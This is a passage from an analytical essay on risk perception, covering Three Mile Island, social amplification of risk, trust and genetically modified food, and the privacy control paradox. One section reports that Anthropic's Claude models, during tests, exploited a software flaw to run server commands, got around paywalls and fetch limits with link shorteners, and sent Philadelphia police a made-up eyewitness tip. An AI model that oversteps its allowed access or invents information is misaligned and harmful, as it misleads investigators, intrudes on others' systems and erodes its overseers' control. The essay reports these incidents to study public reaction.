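Fischhoff added that experts who consider only deaths still make a value judgement when they choose how to count them. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per thousand miners. Both figures were correct, and they differed because each miner was producing more coal. An energy planner might prefer the first measure and a miners' union the second, and more data would not settle which of them was right.

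In *Defining Risk* (1984), Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope concluded that choosing a definition of risk is a political act, since it expresses somebody's view of which harms matter. The same applies to choosing deaths per terawatt-hour as a measure, which makes nuclear power look much better than coal. This measure counts a child's death the same as a 90-year-old's, leaves out injuries and abandoned towns, and does not record whether the people who died had used the electricity. Nuclear power might well still look better than coal if an analyst included these things, because coal smoke also reaches people who never agreed to breathe it.

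### Three Mile Island and signal events

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the roughly two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, less than that from a chest X-ray.

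Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) pointed out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident, but few accidents in American history have had such serious consequences for society. They listed the financial ruin of the plant's owner, stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world and greater public opposition. Some of the industry's decline would have happened anyway, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders several years earlier.

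Slovic called an accident a signal when it changes beliefs about a technology by more than its direct damage would suggest. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because the public already knows that trains sometimes crash and roughly how often. A small accident in an unfamiliar system may lead people to think that its managers do not understand it and that worse accidents will follow.

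This can be a sensible way to learn. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent confident that serious reactor accidents happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they happen once in 500. Then one accident occurs in the first 500 reactor-years. This is nearly eight times as likely at the higher rate, so her confidence in the lower rate should fall to about 54 per cent. Her overall estimate of the chance of an accident more than triples, even though the accident killed nobody. One more train wreck would barely change her estimate of the risk of train travel, because the accident rate is already well known from thousands of earlier journeys.

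Whatever people believed about radiation, the accident at Three Mile Island gave them good evidence that the nuclear industry was bad at learning from its mistakes. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the warning from Davis-Besse had never reached its operators.

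### How a small event grows

Slovic also wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* with seven other researchers. The paper aims to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes produce huge public reactions. It borrows the idea of amplification from communications theory, where a signal can gain or lose strength each time someone passes it on.

Suppose a factory leaks four litres of solvent into a river. An engineer measures the leak and reports it to the company, which issues a statement. A regulator, a local newspaper, a campaign group and people living downstream pass the news on. Kasperson and colleagues call each of these people and groups an amplification station. A station takes in only part of the information it receives, interprets it, attaches values to it and sends out a new message. The engineer's "four litres" may become "below the legal limit" in the company's statement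 and "chemicals in our river" at a residents' meeting, without anyone lying.

The researchers named four properties of information that affect the outcome. One is volume, since many stories can raise concern even if each is accurate. Disputes between experts are another, because they suggest that nobody really understands the hazard. The other two are dramatization and symbolism. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor frightened people around the world.

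Residents then interpret the news using mental shortcuts, their own values and the views of the groups they belong to. They also consider what the leak implies about the future, which gives it value as a signal. If the river gets a bad reputation, people may avoid it long after the solvent has gone.

Their reactions may lower house prices, raise the factory's insurance premiums and lead politicians to demand new rules. These effects become news in turn and can spread to companies that had nothing to do with the leak. In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including their own, fell by more than 25 per cent.

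Public reactions can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of operation.

### Hazards that people ignore

The same process can make a serious hazard seem small. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, cancer-causing substances that can contaminate peanut butter. The US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year to radon. But the gas has no smell or colour, the deaths occur one at a time among many other cases of lung cancer, and no company put the gas in people's homes. Journalists have no accident to report and campaigners have nobody to blame, so few warnings reach homeowners, and those that do seem undramatic.

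Specialists can also leave a danger out of what they tell the public. When the Environmental Protection Agency acted against the farm fumigant ethylene dibromide in 1984, it concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater, which already worried the public. Its staff knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air, but the public heard mainly about food and water.

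The framework is better at describing public reactions than predicting them, because a researcher can label either alarm or indifference afterwards, as amplification or attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict which hazards cause alarm. They also denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, but it is hard to say that a reaction has amplified something without a starting point, and in practice they used the experts' assessment.

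### The false tip in Philadelphia

A signal event may involve little direct harm, as a recent incident with an AI agent shows. On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites and computer systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

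The case that drew the most comment from the police and local press began on 18 July. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

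The false tip did very little direct harm because no detective followed it up. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. A more convincing tip that reached an investigator could have wasted days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

The delay in reporting the tip was harder to excuse. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving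 families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". It said most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and said it was changing its training. It also notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House.

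Headlines about the same disclosures differed widely in tone. A local television station ran *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026), which conveyed the lack of harm, while the technology site Futurism ran *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). Engadget ran *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), while a trade publication for online marketers used the milder *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Engadget's wording was dramatic but had some basis, since running commands on a server through a software flaw is a way of breaking in.

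The police reaction fits the idea of a signal event well. The police complained mainly about the company's slowness and what its systems might do to real investigations. Neither complaint depends on how much damage this tip did. The incident suggested that an agent might invent an eyewitness account without being told to lie, and that its developer might not notice for more than two months.

Whether the incident changed public opinion or policy is less clear. Headlines do not measure how worried readers were. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that a White House task force responded to another disclosure, of 20 incomplete visa applications, by demanding that AI companies immediately report unauthorized behaviour by agents. The article is weak evidence of cause and effect, and it also reports that President Trump created the task force on 4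 October, before Anthropic published anything about these cases. There had also been more serious incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during earlier security exercises, which a misunderstanding had left connected to the internet.

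If people judge agents by the incidents they hear about, they may also come to fear the more open companies most. For 72 days no amplification station had any information about the Philadelphia tip, and the public learned of it because Anthropic looked through its logs and published what it found. A developer that never looked through its logs would have had no such headlines.

### Values and factual beliefs

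Separating values from beliefs about facts helps in deciding how much weight public judgement deserves. Consent is mostly a matter of values, since no measurement can refute a voter who thinks it worse to impose a danger on people than to let them choose it. The same is true of fairness between those who benefit and those who are exposed to the danger, and of how much people alive now owe to later generations. Slovic and Fischhoff make a good case that a democracy may weigh these values and that experts have no special authority over them.

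Whether people can control a hazard, whether scientists understand it and how often it kills are questions of fact, and the public can get them wrong. Catastrophic potential involves questions of both fact and value. How many people a reactor accident could kill is a question of fact, and the quarter of respondents who expected at least 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year probably guessed far too high. But someone who knows the right number may still think a thousand deaths in one town are worse than a thousand scattered across a country, because they also destroy the town.

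Gut dread is harder to classify. Living in fear is unpleasant, so a government has some reason to reduce people's fear. However, officials could do so as easily with an advertising campaign as with a better safety system, and the campaign would leave the danger unchanged.

One test is to correct people's factual beliefs and see whether their preferences change. League members who learned the technical estimate for X-rays might start to worry about them. If others learned how many people a reactor accident would probably kill and still opposed reactors, their objection would be more likely to rest on values. This test would address much of Sunstein's complaint about error without making the death toll the only thing that counts.

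But values can also weigh against precaution. After Germany closed its reactors, air pollution killed an estimated 1,100 more people a year, who had not individually agreed to that risk either. The public also has no single set of values for officials to adopt, since the Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth for risk and the League ranked it first.

In the Philadelphia case, the police and the victims' families had not agreed to take part in a company's tests, which would be a valid complaint even if every false tip went to spam. But whether AI agents are out of control is a factual question, and readers would need to know how many test runs had passed without such an incident to judge it.

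### News coverage and expert error

A critic can reply that public concern also depends on what sells newspapers. Combs and Slovic (1979) counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers. Diseases killed roughly 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. People's estimates of how often each cause of death occurred tended to follow the coverage. This correlation does not prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already find interesting. Either way, the correlation is a reason to doubt that the amount of concern about a hazard reflects careful thought about consent or fairness.

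The false tip made an appealing story because it involved a real murder, an invented witness and angry police. None of the headlines quoted above mentions Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around a limit, which lacked that appeal but may be just as informative about how agents treat restrictions. Frightening impressions are also hard to correct. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring statements can cancel out alarming ones, even in balanced coverage, and cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

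Defenders of public judgement answer that experts make similar mistakes when they lack data and must rely on judgement. In 1976, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke reported asking seven leading engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the right answer. The builders then raised the embankment until it failed, and all seven ranges missed, when three or four should have contained the answer if they had been well chosen. Seven judgements about one embankment are not independent, but the engineers were clearly too sure of themselves.

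Expert error is a reason for wider margins of uncertainty, but it does not make the public's estimates correct. It matters most for new technologies, which have few past accidents to check a judgement against. Anthropic was judging its own products when it assessed the impact as minimal, a problem that outside evaluators have since taken up. Its assessment also covered only the cases it had found so far.

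## The view that trust, benefit and values decide acceptance, and the case of genetic engineering

Few people can check how dangerous a new technology is. Some researchers think people therefore rely on things they know more about, such as whether they trust the companies and regulators involved, whether the technology is useful, and whether it fits their idea of a good society. On this view, dread may result from people's attitudes as much as it causes them. Someone who distrusts a company may well call its product frightening and uncontrollable, but would describe the same product more calmly if it came from a hospital. Genetic engineering is the main test case, because Europeans accepted some of its uses and resisted others.

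### Asilomar and its aftermath

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976.

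*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that leading scientists in genetic engineering quickly regretted having warned the public about such remote risks. People judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, so discussing an unlikely accident can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence indicates. The paper quotes a 1978 account of the dispute, in which the public first praised the scientists for acting responsibly. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, people began to talk as if laboratories were "full of raging beasts", and critics turned on the scientists who had called for restraint.

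The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended more calmly. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments after Harvard University announced plans for a new laboratory. A panel of local residents heard evidence for months and recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed early in 1977. Supporters of the trust view can point out that the hazard had not changed, but people whom residents had reason to trust had now examined it. However, the panel also gave the city more control over the research, so this case alone cannot show whether trust or control explains the outcome.

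### Accepted medicines and resisted foods

In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria, and diabetics adopted it with little protest. Genetically modified foods met much more opposition in Europe. Dutch protests began in the autumn of 1996, when a shipment of modified maize reached Rotterdam. *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000) reports that by November 1999 Europeans had become increasingly opposed to modified foods but still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology.

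The traits in the psychometric questionnaires do not obviously predict this split. In a 1985 study, laypeople placed DNA technology as a whole high on unknown risk and moderately high on dread. A defender of the dread explanation could reply that medicines and foods differ on these traits. A patient knows that she is taking insulin and has agreed to it, while a shopper may not know that the soya in a biscuit comes from a modified plant.

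The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist offers some evidence against that reply in *Poorer European Countries are Less Concerned about Biotechnology than Richer Countries* (2001). He compared average opinions in 17 countries, using interviews from 1996 and 1997. Countries that saw more risk in food biotechnology supported it less (rank correlation −0.65), but countries that saw more risk in medical uses were no less supportive of them (0.02).

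Siegrist had expected richer countries to be less enthusiastic, because people who already have plenty gain less from a new technology. Support for food uses fell as national income rose, with a correlation of −0.73. But support for medical uses was almost as strongly correlated with income (−0.66), and his explanation fits that result less well, since rich people presumably want cures as much as poor people do. Newspapers in richer countries also published a larger share of articles that mentioned only risks. There were too few countries to tell whether wealth, newspapers or something else made the difference.

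### Missing benefits

Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, suspected that many people saw no benefits in genetically modified food, whereas officials and companies often assumed that everyone could see the benefits and that opponents must be overestimating the risks. The suspicion came from group discussions in ten European countries, in which participants asked why anyone would change food that was already good and plentiful. Participants had similar doubts about breeding pigs for organ transplants when governments could instead persuade more people to carry donor cards.

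Gaskell and colleagues tested the idea with a 1999 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. They grouped respondents by whether they agreed that genetically modified food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations. They compared how many in each group thought society should encourage such food.

| Group | Sees a benefit | Sees a risk | Share of respondents | Would encourage GM food |
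|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | yes | no | 14% | 81% |
| Trade-off | yes | yes | 18% | 52% |
| Uninterested | no | no | 6% | 27% |
| Sceptical | no | yes | 62% | 17% |

Among people who saw a risk, support for modified food was 35 percentage points higher if they also saw a benefit (52 per cent against 17). Among people who saw no benefit, support was only 10 points higher if they also saw no risk (27 per cent against 17). If these differences reflect cause and effect, convincing the sceptical majority that the food was useful would have changed many more minds than convincing them that it was safe. The table covers only the 4,524 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it makes Europeans look more decided than they were.

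Gaskell and colleagues went further and suggested that many sceptics rejected the food because they saw no benefit in it, without thinking much about its risks. The evidence is a statistical interaction, in which perceived risk had less effect on support among people who saw less benefit. Among people who strongly agreed that the food was beneficial, predicted support was about 0.7 points lower for those who saw the most risk than for those who saw the least. Among people who saw no benefit, the gap was about 0.3 points.

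That part of the argument is weaker. After Gaskell and colleagues accounted for trust, knowledge and other characteristics, adding the interaction between perceived risk and perceived benefit raised the share of variation explained only from 27.0 to 27.3 per cent. Most people who saw no benefit already opposed the food, so perceived risk had little room to lower their support further. The researchers called their conclusion tentative.

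The comparison with mobile phones is more persuasive. Newspapers in many countries had reported fears that phones might damage the brain, especially in children, but sales kept rising because people found phones useful. People also choose whether to carry a phone, as Gaskell and colleagues noted, but they could not choose whether to eat genetically modified food when it was unlabelled. In the United States, where people resisted such food less, 69 per cent called it useful, compared with 46 per cent in Europe.

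### Trust in the people behind the technology

In *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, Siegrist (2000) had earlier argued that most people know too little about gene technology to judge it directly, so they rely on the institutions that use it. Those who trust these institutions see more benefit and less risk in the technology. Trust therefore affects acceptance only indirectly, through perceived benefit and perceived risk, which determine whether people accept the technology.

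Siegrist tested this on answers from 1,001 people in Switzerland, using structural equation modelling. In this method, the researcher proposes which variables affect which others, works out the correlations that would result, and compares them with those in the data. Siegrist's model fitted well.

A model can fit the data well even if it has the direction of causation wrong. Suppose trust and perceived benefit have a correlation of 0.6, and perceived benefit and acceptance have a correlation of 0.5. If trust makes people see benefits, and seeing benefits makes them accept the technology, then trust and acceptance should have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The predicted correlation is also 0.30 if accepting the technology makes people see its benefits, and seeing benefits makes them trust the companies that make it. Siegrist's full model has more causal paths, but the same problem arises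 whenever researchers measure all the variables at the same time.

Slovic added in 1993 that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. He had asked students how news stories about a nearby nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. They said bad news would lower their trust far more than good news would raise it. The main exception was news that a local board had the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic thought the difference arose partly because accidents and lies are definite events that newspapers report, while years of safe operation are not, and partly because people find bad news more believable.

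This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose that an honest company conceals one incident in 100 and a secretive one conceals one in five, and that a resident thinks her local company is equally likely to be either. If it promptly reports an incident, her confidence that it is honest should rise only from 50 to about 55 per cent, because secretive companies also report most incidents. If she instead discovers that it concealed one, her confidence should fall to about 5 per cent, and it would take about 14 prompt reports to return it to 50 per cent. The same reasoning may help explain why the Philadelphia police objected so strongly to the delay in telling them about the false tip.

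Not everyone would react to the same news in this way. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) describes a continuing debate about whether trust is fragile or lasting, and examines whether people's existing beliefs matter. A committed supporter of nuclear power may dismiss a report of a leak, and an opponent may dismiss a clean inspection. Ratings of imaginary headlines also cannot show how long a loss of trust would last.

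### A common source in feeling

If trust, perceived benefit and perceived risk all reflect a general liking or dislike of a technology, they may have less to do with each other than their correlations suggest. People who see more benefit in a technology usually see less risk in it, even though something can be both very useful and very dangerous, like a powerful drug. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), proposed that people derive both judgements from their feelings about the technology, a mental shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

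They tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, they made some participants answer under time pressure, which left less opportunity for analysis. The link between high benefit and low risk became stronger, as expected if people in a hurry rely more on feelings. In the second, they told participants about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, for example that nuclear power had large benefits, and measured whether opinions about the other changed. Participants told of large benefits tended to judge the risk as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risk.

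Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment in two larger studies of three technologies. They again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit. The one exception was that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. If a simple liking or disliking fed into both judgements, it should have made the technology seem riskier. Some participants may also have reasoned instead of consulting their feelings, for example by inferring that engineers have had good reason to make a very useful technology safe.

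The affect heuristic is a problem for both Gaskell's and Siegrist's explanations. A person who finds modified food disgusting may tell an interviewer that it is risky and has no benefits, and that she doesn't trust the companies selling it. Her answers would put her in the sceptical group in the table, but learning about a benefit might not change her mind. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, found support for this interpretation in three sets of British data on modified food. They concluded that trust in regulators was a sign of acceptance, not a cause of it. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) similarly reported that people's attitudes to the food seemed to determine whether they trusted a source of information, and that this trust did not seem to affect how they reacted to the information.

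### Values and group loyalty

People's feelings about a technology may come from their idea of how society should work. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that people pay attention to dangers when doing so supports their preferred way of life. Dan Kahan and his colleagues developed this into a theory called cultural cognition, which places people on two scales, from individualist to communitarian and from hierarchical to egalitarian. Individualists value commerce and tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while egalitarians associate industry with inequality and more readily believe that it is dangerous.

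Kahan's group also ran experiments on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which few Americans knew much about. They gave people with different values the same information about its risks and benefits. People inclined to doubt environmental dangers concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, while those inclined to believe in such dangers concluded the opposite. In other experiments, people were more willing to believe an expert who seemed to share their values. Correcting factual beliefs may therefore fail to separate facts from values, because people accept or reject the correction according to their values.

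This led to an argument with Sunstein. In a 2006 review of his *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued that a dispute over nuclear power or guns is often a dispute about what kind of society to live in. If experts settled it by cost-benefit analysis, they said, voters would lose their say on that question and it would remain unanswered. Sunstein replied that most of what they called culture was ordinary human error. People with little information copy the beliefs of those around them, he said, and a group can be wrong about how many people a hazard kills. He agreed that governments should respect people's values, but said they should not defer to people's factual mistakes.

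The two sides are partly discussing different questions. Kahan's experiments explain how people come to hold a belief, but a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. If egalitarians overestimate the deaths from a chemical because they distrust industry, their estimate is still too high.

Researchers have also questioned the evidence for the theory. Siegrist cited several studies that found only weak correlations between worldviews and the risks that concern people, and Sjöberg has argued that cultural theories explain only a small part of the differences in perceived risk. Douglas herself complained that Kahan's scales followed American political disputes too closely.

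### AI in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when a government hands work over to AI. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. Each description was randomly chosen to show either human officials doing the work as they do now or AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added a paragraph about a drawback, either that the state would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

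Reading about AI and its benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased participants' sense of having lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Trust and perceived control can therefore move in opposite directions. A government could become more trusted for its efficiency while its citizens felt less able to influence it.

When the description included a drawback, trust fell below its level for human officials. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 for human officials to about 5.4, whichever drawback participants read about. Between 66 and 71 per cent of them then wanted the state to use less AI, even though they had also read about the benefits.

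The experiment supports the claim that benefits increase trust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Participants compared human officials as they are now with AI that worked well, so the promise of a better service may have raised trust regardless of who provided it. A comparison with human officials described as equally efficient would have tested this. The questions about control were also broad. One asked whether "anonymous forces" made decisions affecting the participant's life, not whether she could stop or reverse a particular action by an AI agent.

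### Trust, perceived risk and support for regulation

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. It covered chatbots, robots and AI in general, at a time when few people had used an agent. Respondents rated their trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems, and how likely AI was to harm them, other Americans and future generations or to cause human extinction. They also said whether they supported slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems.

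People who trusted AI companies and AI systems were less likely to want development slowed, while people who trusted governments were more likely to want it slowed. Whether trust goes with acceptance therefore depends on whom or what people trust. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in governments also covered whether governments had the power to regulate AI, so the measure partly reflected belief that regulation would work. The link between trust in governments and wanting slower development was much weaker when the researchers used only the question about trust itself.

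Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions much better than any kind of trust did. With the other factors held constant, people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing development and 0.59 higher in support for bans. The largest figure for any kind of trust was 0.18. This counts against any version of the view in which perceived risk hardly matters, although support for a ban is not the opposite of willingness to use a product. The analysis also left out perceived benefit, so it cannot show whether benefit matters more than risk, as it seemed to for modified food.

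Taking perceived risk into account roughly halved the association between trust in AI systems and support for slowing development, from −0.37 to −0.18. Siegrist's model would predict this if trust works partly by making AI seem safer. But the association would also shrink if people trusted AI less because they already thought it dangerous. Bullock and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test cause and effect.

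Political orientation was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI development, and conservatives were only slightly more likely to support bans. Cultural cognition theory predicts a larger division on issues that have become matters of group loyalty, so AI had probably not become one by 2023. But political orientation is only a rough substitute for Kahan's scales, and the nanotechnology experiments suggest that opinions can divide as people learn more.

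### Trust as cause or consequence

Perceived benefit, unlike dread, explains why people who considered a technology risky supported it in one use and opposed it in another. The case for trust as a separate cause is weaker. In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), Siegrist reviewed the research since his original study and concluded that most of it consists of surveys that reveal little about causes. He called for experiments to test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

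A common explanation of why trust matters, that people rely on it when they know little about a hazard, has also failed an important test. In 2000 Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported, from a study of 90 students, that trust in the authorities was related to perceived risk only for hazards that people felt they knew little about. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards. People who trusted the authorities more saw less risk, but the relationship was slightly stronger among those who felt well informed.

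In an analysis they had not fully planned in advance, Pauer and colleagues found that trust was more closely related to perceived risk when people felt they had less control over a hazard than they wanted. The difference was small, with standardized coefficients of −0.13 at low control and −0.10 at high control. If it holds for AI agents, trust in developers and regulators would be somewhat more closely related to perceived risk for the colleagues whose messages an agent deleted than for the manager who thought she could stop it.

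## The view that a feeling of control makes people complacent, and the case of surveillance

People can be calm about a technology because they trust its makers, like what it does for them, or feel in control of it. Some researchers worry less about exaggerated fear than about this calm becoming complacency, which means less concern or checking than the assessed risk warrants. A reactor explosion alarms people at once, but a harm that builds up slowly and out of sight, after each person has clicked "agree", may cause little concern however large it becomes. Researchers have studied complacency most closely in surveillance, especially companies' collection of personal data.

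A woman who types the date of her period into a fertility app gives away very little, and may do so for years without harm. After the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion in 2022, privacy experts urged women to delete these apps in case their records were used against them. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, found that 82 per cent of Americans did not know that the federal health privacy law does not stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers. The danger was delayed and hard to observe, which are traits of unknown risk, but it had little of the catastrophe that people dread.

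### More control, more disclosure

In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein distinguished the release of personal information from other people's access to it and their use of it. Facebook's settings let a user decide who sees her photograph, but she has little control over what a friend does with it afterwards. The researchers suspected that people who feel in control of the release stop thinking about access and use.

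In their first experiment, they invited 132 students to join a campus networking site that was supposedly about to open, and asked them 40 questions about their lives. They told about half the students that the site would publish a profile containing all their answers, and the rest that a random draw would pick only half of the profiles for publication. The draw made it less likely that anyone would see an embarrassing answer, but it also left publication to chance. Students who faced the draw answered 61.5 per cent of the intrusive questions, while those who were certain of publication answered 80.8 per cent. The difference, about 0.7 standard deviations, is fairly large for a psychology experiment.

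Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap, although students who faced the draw might have seen no point in filling in a profile that might never appear. The gap was widest for intrusive questions, and these students did not write noticeably less when asked open-ended questions about their courses. Whether control explains the gap is less clear, because students in both groups could skip any question and none could withdraw an answer later. Some may simply have distrusted a website that published profiles by lottery.

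The second experiment repeated the comparison with 200 students and also varied the audience. Half were told that academic staff, as well as students, could read the profiles. Students who faced the draw answered fewer intrusive questions if staff had access, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Those who were certain of publication reacted much less to staff access, though it is unclear how much less because the two statistics printed for that comparison contradict each other. Students reported feeling less in control when publication depended on the draw, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

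The third experiment is the closest to a real privacy setting. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and said they planned to publish the answers anonymously in a research bulletin. One group read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. A second group could tick a single box to allow publication of all their answers, and a third had a separate box for each question. A fourth had the single box and could also allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify.

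Students in every group could keep an answer out of the bulletin by leaving the question blank. But the share of questions they answered and let the researchers publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than with no box, and about 36 points higher with a box for each question. Everyone in the fourth group agreed to publish all three personal details, and they were about as willing to answer the sensitive questions as students whose details stayed private.

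Brandimarte and colleagues called this a control paradox, because a measure meant to protect people led them to expose themselves more. They thought the boxes worked by calming students' worries about privacy, but in their analysis reported worry accounted for only about an eighth to a quarter of the increase. Asking permission may also have made the researchers look more trustworthy.

They acknowledged that no objective standard determines how much a student ought to reveal. They argued that the students made a mistake because their reactions were inconsistent. The students reacted to a box that did nothing to reduce the danger of publication, but not to details that increased it.

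### Choosing exposure and controlling the outcome

An earlier version of this research, *Privacy Concerns and Information Disclosure* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and colleagues, 2009), described the effect as an illusion of control. The term comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it in 1975 for an expectation of success that is higher than the odds justify. In one of her experiments, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket and others were handed one. When Langer's team later asked the workers how much they would sell their tickets for, those who had picked their own wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

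The workers may have believed that the tickets they chose were luckier, or they may have known the odds and dreaded how they would feel if they sold a ticket they had picked and it won. Loran Nordgren and two colleagues gave this anticipated regret a central role in 2007, when they argued that "control" covers both choosing whether to be exposed to a risk, which they called volition, and being able to affect the outcome once exposed. *Consumers' evaluation of volition, control, anticipated regret, and perceived food health risk* later applied the distinction to people buying kale at a market in Kenya. A shopper decides whether to buy the kale (volition) and can make it safer by washing and cooking it (control over the outcome).

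Nordgren and colleagues reported that people saw less risk when they could affect the outcome, but more when they had chosen to be exposed to the risk, because they expected to blame themselves if things went badly. This helps explain why studies of control have produced such mixed results. Starr's accident figures, for example, could not be used to separate the two effects.

The privacy experiments don't fit this finding well. A checkbox permitting publication gave students a choice about exposure, which should have made them more worried, but students with the checkbox reported less worry. Perhaps they mistook the choice to permit publication for control over what would happen next. A manager who chooses to connect an AI agent to her inbox could likewise mistake that choice for control over what the agent does there.

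### Acceptance, false confidence and resignation

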